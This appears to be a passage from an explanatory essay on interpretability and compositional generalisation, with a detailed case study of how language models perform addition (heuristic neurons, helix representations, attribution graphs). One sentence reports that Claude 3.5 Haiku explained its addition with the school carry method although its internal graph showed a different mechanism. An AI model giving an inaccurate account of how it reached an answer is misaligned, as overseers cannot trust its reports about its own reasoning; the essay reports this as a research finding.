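The probe in the three-factor example failed because the directions of factors 1 and 3 overlap. If they were perpendicular, the strength of one would not affect a reading along the other. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues more generally that models that turn images into vectors can generalise to unseen combinations only if the factors add linearly and are perpendicular.

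Whether this holds for a particular network depends on how later layers read the factors. FISTA handled new combinations of thousands of factors, even though there were more factors than dimensions and so they could not all be orthogonal. The factors therefore don't need to be orthogonal if the readout can solve a sparse nonlinear problem. A single linear readout needs much more separation between them.

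Right angles between factors make success in new combinations more likely but don't prove it, because random words can produce right angles too. As with roles, a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the network lacks a rule.

### Combining circuits

If a network has a reusable circuit for each of several simple operations, we might be able to join the circuits to perform compound operations. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) tests a version of this on string operations such as copying, reversing, repeating and swapping items. It represents each circuit as a mask that marks which model components to keep, and joins two circuits by keeping every component in either one.

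The reverse circuit got up to 96% of reversals right and the swap circuit got 27%, but together they got only 45%. The added components evidently interfered with the reverse circuit. The paper also reports joined circuits that could do subtasks neither original could, which is better evidence of composition. Other successes may come from overlap between circuits. For instance, the repeat circuit did 90% of copying tasks correctly, but most of the small copy circuit was inside the other circuits.

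A union of components also loses order. Suppose one circuit reverses a string and another moves its first letter to the end. Reversing "abcd" and then moving the first letter gives "cbad", while moving the first letter and then reversing gives "adcb". The union contains the same two circuits in both cases, so, like a bag of features, it doesn't determine which operation comes first.

According to *CircuitTree* (2026), earlier work combined only a few circuits and mostly checked whether the result could still do the old tasks. The paper instead extracts circuits for individual speech sounds from an English sound classifier and composes them into a classifier for syllables. Syllables are a useful target because the order of sounds matters. "Cat" and "tack" contain the same three sounds, so a method that only detects which sounds are present could not tell them apart. If the circuits combine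 by a rule, the classifier should recognise syllables that were not used to build or tune it, including pairs that differ only in order.

### Choosing which combinations to hold out

In a test of new combinations, every part must appear somewhere in training, because a rule for combining colours and shapes can't supply the vector for a star if the training data contained no stars. Each part should also appear with several others, because we can't use the data to separate parts that always occur together.

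Seeing every part in several combinations may still not be enough. Suppose we have ten colours and ten shapes whose vectors add, and the training data pair the first five colours only with the first five shapes, and the last five only with the last five. The researcher sees 50 of the 100 objects, and every part appears in five combinations. But we could add the same vector to each of the first five colours and subtract it from each of the first five shapes without changing any training object. This would change the predictions for colours from one group with shapes from the other. The earlier set of 19 objects, with circles in all ten colours and all ten shapes in red, avoids this problem because it links all the parts.

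Holding out more combinations in stages is more informative than choosing one number, since no single number is correct. The stages can start with a random tenth and continue until only a linked set like the 19 objects remains. An exact additive rule should predict equally well at every stage. If the activations are noisy, its error should rise gradually as fewer examples remain, while a method that relies on similar examples should get much worse when whole blocks are missing.

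The comparison should include the best prediction available from a memorised list. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the vectors are (3, 1) for red circle, (3, 2) for red square and (5, 1) for green circle. If green square, (5, 2), is held out, addition predicts it exactly. Averaging the three known vectors gives an error of about 1.5, while copying green circle gives an error of 1, so copying is the stronger baseline. Copying would also give the right answer if the test only checked whether the object was green. The test should therefore require an answer that depends on both parts, or use cases where the most similar known examples are misleading.

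Barin-Pacela and colleagues' test does the latter. In the version with ten active factors, a test input can share up to nine of them with training inputs that lack the first factor, but only one with training inputs that have it. A list that returns the label of the most similar training example would therefore usually label the first factor absent. The first factor's strength is above 0.5 in half of the test inputs, so this list would score about 50%, compared with 83% for the linear probe.

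The held-out combinations must also stay out of every step of the analysis, including training the dictionary, fitting the rule and choosing thresholds. Someone using a published SAE usually can't ensure this, because its training text was so broad. Holding combinations out of the later steps still tests the rule, but it doesn't test whether the dictionary's directions generalise.

### Separating the network from the dictionary

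When a prediction fails on a new combination, researchers should first check whether the unedited network handles that combination. They can ask it questions whose answers depend on how the parts combine, and compare its answers with the results from the latents.

| Does the network answer correctly? | Do the latents and the rule predict correctly? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The rule extends to this combination |
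| Yes | No | The dictionary or the rule has missed something |
| No | Yes | Later layers may not use the information, or the researcher's map is doing the work |
| No | No | The network may have failed, so the case says little about the dictionary |

If the network succeeds and the latents fail, the next step is to swap the network's activations without passing them through the SAE. If a restricted linear swap gives the right output for new combinations, the network has reusable parts that the dictionary misses. If the swap fails, the parts may be at another layer or token, or the network may represent them nonlinearly.

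To find the faulty step in the SAE, researchers can keep its directions and search for a new code for each input, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues did. If this fixes the predictions, the encoder was at fault. If it doesn't, they can retrain the SAE on data that include the missing combinations. An improvement would suggest that the original directions depended on which features had occurred together. Researchers then need to test the new dictionary on different held-out combinations, because it might have improved only by adding a latent for each new pair.

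These checks use combinations that are new to the researcher, but a large language model has probably seen most of them in training. To test whether the network itself can generalise, researchers have to withhold combinations from its training data too, which usually means training a small model from scratch. They could train one copy with the chosen combinations and another without them, then apply the same dictionary method and swaps to both. If only the first copy answers correctly, it has learned something about those combinations that the second could not infer from their parts.

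## Addition in language models judged by every test

Addition is a convenient test case for all six conditions. The numbers from 0 to 99 form 10,000 addition problems, each with a known answer, and a rule that works for some of them should work for the rest. Researchers have also given seemingly conflicting accounts of how language models add. One group found a loose collection of neurons, which sounds like a list, while another found a geometric procedure, which sounds like a system. A third account, based on attribution graphs, has elements of both.

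### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models on arithmetic problems they answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe can read the answer at the last token from layer 16 on. From that layer on, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, are enough to produce it.

The researchers plotted how strongly each of these neurons fires for different pairs of numbers, and many plots showed a simple pattern. For example, one neuron fires on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. A neuron counted as matching a pattern if its most strongly activating prompts overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that fit the pattern. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation matched at least one pattern.

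Here is how four invented neurons would add 36 and 59, if each adds 1 to the score of every answer that fits its pattern:

| Pattern | 85 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum between 88 and 97 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum between 93 and 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum is a multiple of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The answer 95 wins although no single neuron picks it out.

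When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. They concluded that the models use an unordered "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that helps predict a model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. It uses heuristics to account for how models compare quantities, such as lengths in different units, but warns that this account does not uniquely identify the mechanism. The same caution applies to addition. A neuron that fires when a sum ends in 5 helps produce the answer, but its firing pattern doesn't explain how the network computed that last digit.

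### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums. Nikankin and colleagues also studied the first two models, so the disagreement isn't just due to the choice of models.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle with period T, the number a has the angle 360° × a/T. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle, which they call the "Clock" algorithm.

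| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What the total means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

The other circles are useful even though the circle with period 100 already gives each whole number from 0 to 99 its own position. On that circle, 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could confuse them, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. All four circles put 95 and 195 in the same place, so only the line separates them.

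To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's activation with the one for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the original answer's score by up to 8.34. Substituting only the nine-dimensional helix fitted to the activation raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions of greatest variance and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

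Adding angles requires multiplication. On the circle with period 10, the cosine of the total angle is

cos 216° × cos 324° − sin 216° × sin 324° = −0.65 − 0.35 = −1

which is the cosine of 180°, the position for numbers ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use this identity, but they could not isolate the multiplication. In GPT-J, they found that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mostly turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum, and that later MLPs turn this helix into an answer. They therefore know roughly where the addition happens but not exactly how.

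### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues made an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In the path for rough size, latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 excite a latent for sums near 92. A path of medium precision helps narrow down the size. In the path for the last digit, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 excite a "lookup" latent for that pair of digits, which excites latents for sums ending in 5. Among numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

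The lookup latents are necessary for the same reason that no unit could pick out just black circles and white triangles. A latent computed directly from the digits that fired for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 would also have to fire for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9. The network can avoid this by first detecting each pair of digits and then combining the pairs whose sums end in 5.

Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" left the rough-size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit expected from adding 9 and 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would suggest 92. Suppressing the lookup latent spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. The last-digit path affects the answer, but these interventions don't behave exactly like replacing one digit with another.

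Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had added the numbers. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1. But the graph for its original answer showed the same lookup and rough-size latents, so the model's explanation is poor evidence of its method.

### How far the accounts agree

The first two accounts can describe the same neuron in different words. Suppose a neuron's input is the cosine of the angle between a sum and 5 on the circle with period 10. The input is 1 for sums ending in 5, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and lower for all other sums. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron fires only for sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call this neuron a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the helix.

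Ameisen and colleagues see their results as broadly consistent with both accounts. Their last-digit and rough-size latents resemble the heuristic neurons, and the two paths resemble a version of the Clock algorithm with one precise and one rough calculation. However, some important latents, such as one for sums starting with 9, can't be described well using the Clock algorithm's circles.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct link. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that write to the subspace for the sum. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced accuracy only to 86%.

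These 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The neurons with period 5 fire in a pattern that repeats each time the sum increases by 5, and they write to the plane of the circle with period 5. For 18 + 4, their outputs add up to an arrow that points to the position of 22 on that circle. Two other neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing only them made neighbouring answers of the wrong parity more likely. Neurons with simple patterns can therefore together carry out the calculation on the circles.

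Many of these neurons may perform the missing multiplication. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. When the model adds hours, days or months, about 17 of the 28 take one reading mostly from the starting point and the other mostly from the number to be added. In ordinary sums, both readings depend on both numbers, so the details remain unclear. Because these neurons multiply, they can avoid the restriction that makes lookup latents necessary in a transcoder. Some of the lookup latents in Claude might therefore reflect the form of the transcoder. No study appears to have checked this by applying all three analyses to one model.

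### A table as one reusable part

Knowing that 6 + 9 ends in 5 doesn't tell you that 7 + 8 does too, so the lookup latents alone could be just a list of up to 100 pairs of digits. But each entry doesn't depend on the tens digits. For numbers below 100, the entry for 6 and 9 works for all 100 sums of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9, such as 36 + 59 and 26 + 49. Combined with a way of estimating the size of the sum, 100 entries can serve all 10,000 sums. Children who learn column addition memorise the same kind of table and use it within a general procedure.

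Lindsey and colleagues found that the latent for 6 and 9 also fires in texts that contain no written sums:

- In a table of astronomical observations, a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes. The model predicts that this one will end at minute 45.
- In a table of costs, each figure is larger than the last by a fixed amount, and the next figure comes from adding it again.
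- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the calculation is again 36 + 59, with a century in front.

In the citation, replacing the latent for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as the table would imply.

The network can therefore combine numbers compositionally even if its knowledge of digit pairs is a list. It is also unclear whether the table is arbitrary. If its entries are just positions on the circle with period 10, researchers should be able to predict the latent for 6 and 9 from the latents for other pairs, but nobody appears to have tried this.

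### Parts and relations

The evidence for the first condition, genuine parts, is strong for the circles and weaker for individual latents. Patching in the fitted helix restores most of the effect of the real activation, and the neurons that write to the circles' planes are necessary for most correct answers in Llama 3.1 8B. Ameisen and colleagues, who studied Claude, found a similar structure in their smaller 18-layer model, but they do not report whether the latent for 6 and 9 reappears in transcoders with other seeds or sizes. They also warn that some of the less important periodic latents may be artefacts.

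The labels of the heuristic neurons are less stable than the neurons. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for important neurons separately in sums written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. The three formats shared a compact set of neurons in Llama 3 8B, but only 53.9% of the shared neurons for addition matched exactly the same pattern families in all three. A neuron can belong to several families, and the average overlap in a neuron's families between two formats was higher, at 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. A neuron may therefore be a genuine part even if its label fits only some of its uses.

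The helix also meets the second condition, repeated relations. On each circle, the step from any number to the next is the same rotation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark report that numbers left out of the fit still follow the curve. The intervention with shuffled numbers shows that the order of the numbers affects the result.

But a network doesn't always use a repeated relation in the obvious way. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 8 + 6 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle and could move halfway round. When they moved the result from such a question into an ordinary sum, the model gave either the number they predicted or a number exactly 100 higher in over 60% of cases. For August plus six months, these answers would be 14 and 114. Circles whose periods all divide 100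 would make the model confuse these two numbers.

The circle of months still represents the starting month at that month's own token. But at the last token, where the model computes the answer, no clear circle for the resulting month appears until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18. Someone who had found only the circle would probably have guessed the wrong calculation.

### The rule and the roles

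The third condition requires a rule of combination, and adding the angles is a rule that covers every pair of numbers. In all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, a helix for the sum fits the activation at the last token well enough to affect the answer, though the effect is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from the helices, they retained about 75% of the performance they got with the real inputs.

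The rule includes interactions, because a sum's position on a circle depends on products of the two numbers' coordinates. On the line, the two contributions add. A model could in principle use only the line, but preliminary results suggest that noise would make GPT-J much less accurate if it did. The rule meets the condition as a description of how the representations combine, although nobody has fully shown how the neurons carry out the rule.

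Addition hardly tests the fourth condition, roles. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, and exchanging their last digits doesn't change the answer either, since 36 + 59 and 39 + 56 are both 95. A network could add correctly without keeping track of which tens digit belonged with which last digit.

Subtraction would be a better test, because 59 − 36 and 36 − 59 have different answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix also works for subtraction, but they always subtracted 23, so only the first number varied. Success with addition might not carry over to subtraction, since Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it.

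Feucht and colleagues come closer to testing roles. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace either the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% accuracy, which shows that the model keeps the two inputs separate at that point. It remains untested whether the number 6 has related representations in both roles, for example as June and as "six months after", but a claim about addition alone does not depend on this condition.

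### Selection and new combinations

Claude 3.5 Haiku provides the best evidence on the fifth condition, selection across layers. In the interpretable connections that Ameisen and colleagues found between addition latents, latents for one of the numbers feed lookup latents, which feed latents for sums with the matching last digit or size. This resembles a rule over classes, because the digits in a lookup latent determine which answers it should promote.

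The surrounding text can also change what the network does with a result. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the latents for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting 9, but they also feed latents that use 9 as an intermediate step. Other latents indicate that the expression continues, and the model outputs 27. Lindsey and colleagues treat this graph, which covers only one expression, as suggestive of a general strategy.

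The condition is therefore only partly met. Nobody appears to have found the pattern in some lookup latents and then used it to predict the connections of others. These connections also do not include attention, which must first bring the two numbers together. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

The strongest results for the sixth condition, success in new combinations, involve new contexts. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on ordinary sums and used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. The answers usually changed to the predicted ones, although the intervention used ten times the normal strength. This result and the change from 1995 to 1998 in Claude show that parts found in ordinary sums can work in other contexts.

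Tests across formats give good evidence that Llama 3 8B uses the same code for answers in each format, but weaker evidence that it adds the same way in each. Naganna and colleagues took sums that the model answered correctly as code or word problems but incorrectly as symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. But they copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could reliably read the answer from layer 19, so the intervention may have copied a finished answer.

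None of these tests systematically leaves out pairs of numbers or shows that the same rule extends to longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from left to right, so it needs to estimate the carry from columns whose digits it hasn't written yet.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model represents this carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 36 + 59, the tens digits add up to 8 and the last digits to 15. The quantity is 15/10 = 1.5, which rounds down to a carry of 1 and gives 9 as the tens digit. In 36 + 64, the quantity would be exactly 1, so a slight underestimate would lose the carry. They found that errors clustered near such boundaries and usually made a digit one too high or one too low. This account includes a carry, unlike the graph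 for Claude, so a verdict on short sums may not apply to long ones.

### The grade

If the heuristic neurons are described only by their patterns, they form an organised list. The neurons are causally important and many of their patterns recur, but the patterns alone don't explain how the network finds the features of a sum that it has to combine.

For sums of two small numbers, the evidence from Llama 3.1 8B supports the higher grade of compositional code. The circles are parts that the network uses, their angles combine by a general rule, and they still work in tasks that the researchers did not use to find them. This grade is provisional because nobody has systematically held out pairs of numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku may deserve the same grade, but the detailed interventions cover only one sum and a few contexts. The evidence is not yet enough to grade either model's addition as a grammar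 of computation.

Systematically exchanging last digits between problems could change the verdict. For example, researchers could take the last-digit part from 26 + 49 = 75 and put it into 31 + 62 = 93. In Llama, this would mean replacing the positions on the period-2, period-5 and period-10 circles while keeping the size information from 31 + 62. The model should then answer 95, the number closest to 93 that ends in 5. Copying the whole source answer would give 75, and an intervention with no effect would give 93.

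The test should cover many pairs of sums that the model answers correctly and that were not used to find the circles. If the exchange usually failed at every layer where the circles affect the answer, the parts would not combine according to the rule, and the grade would drop to "organised list".
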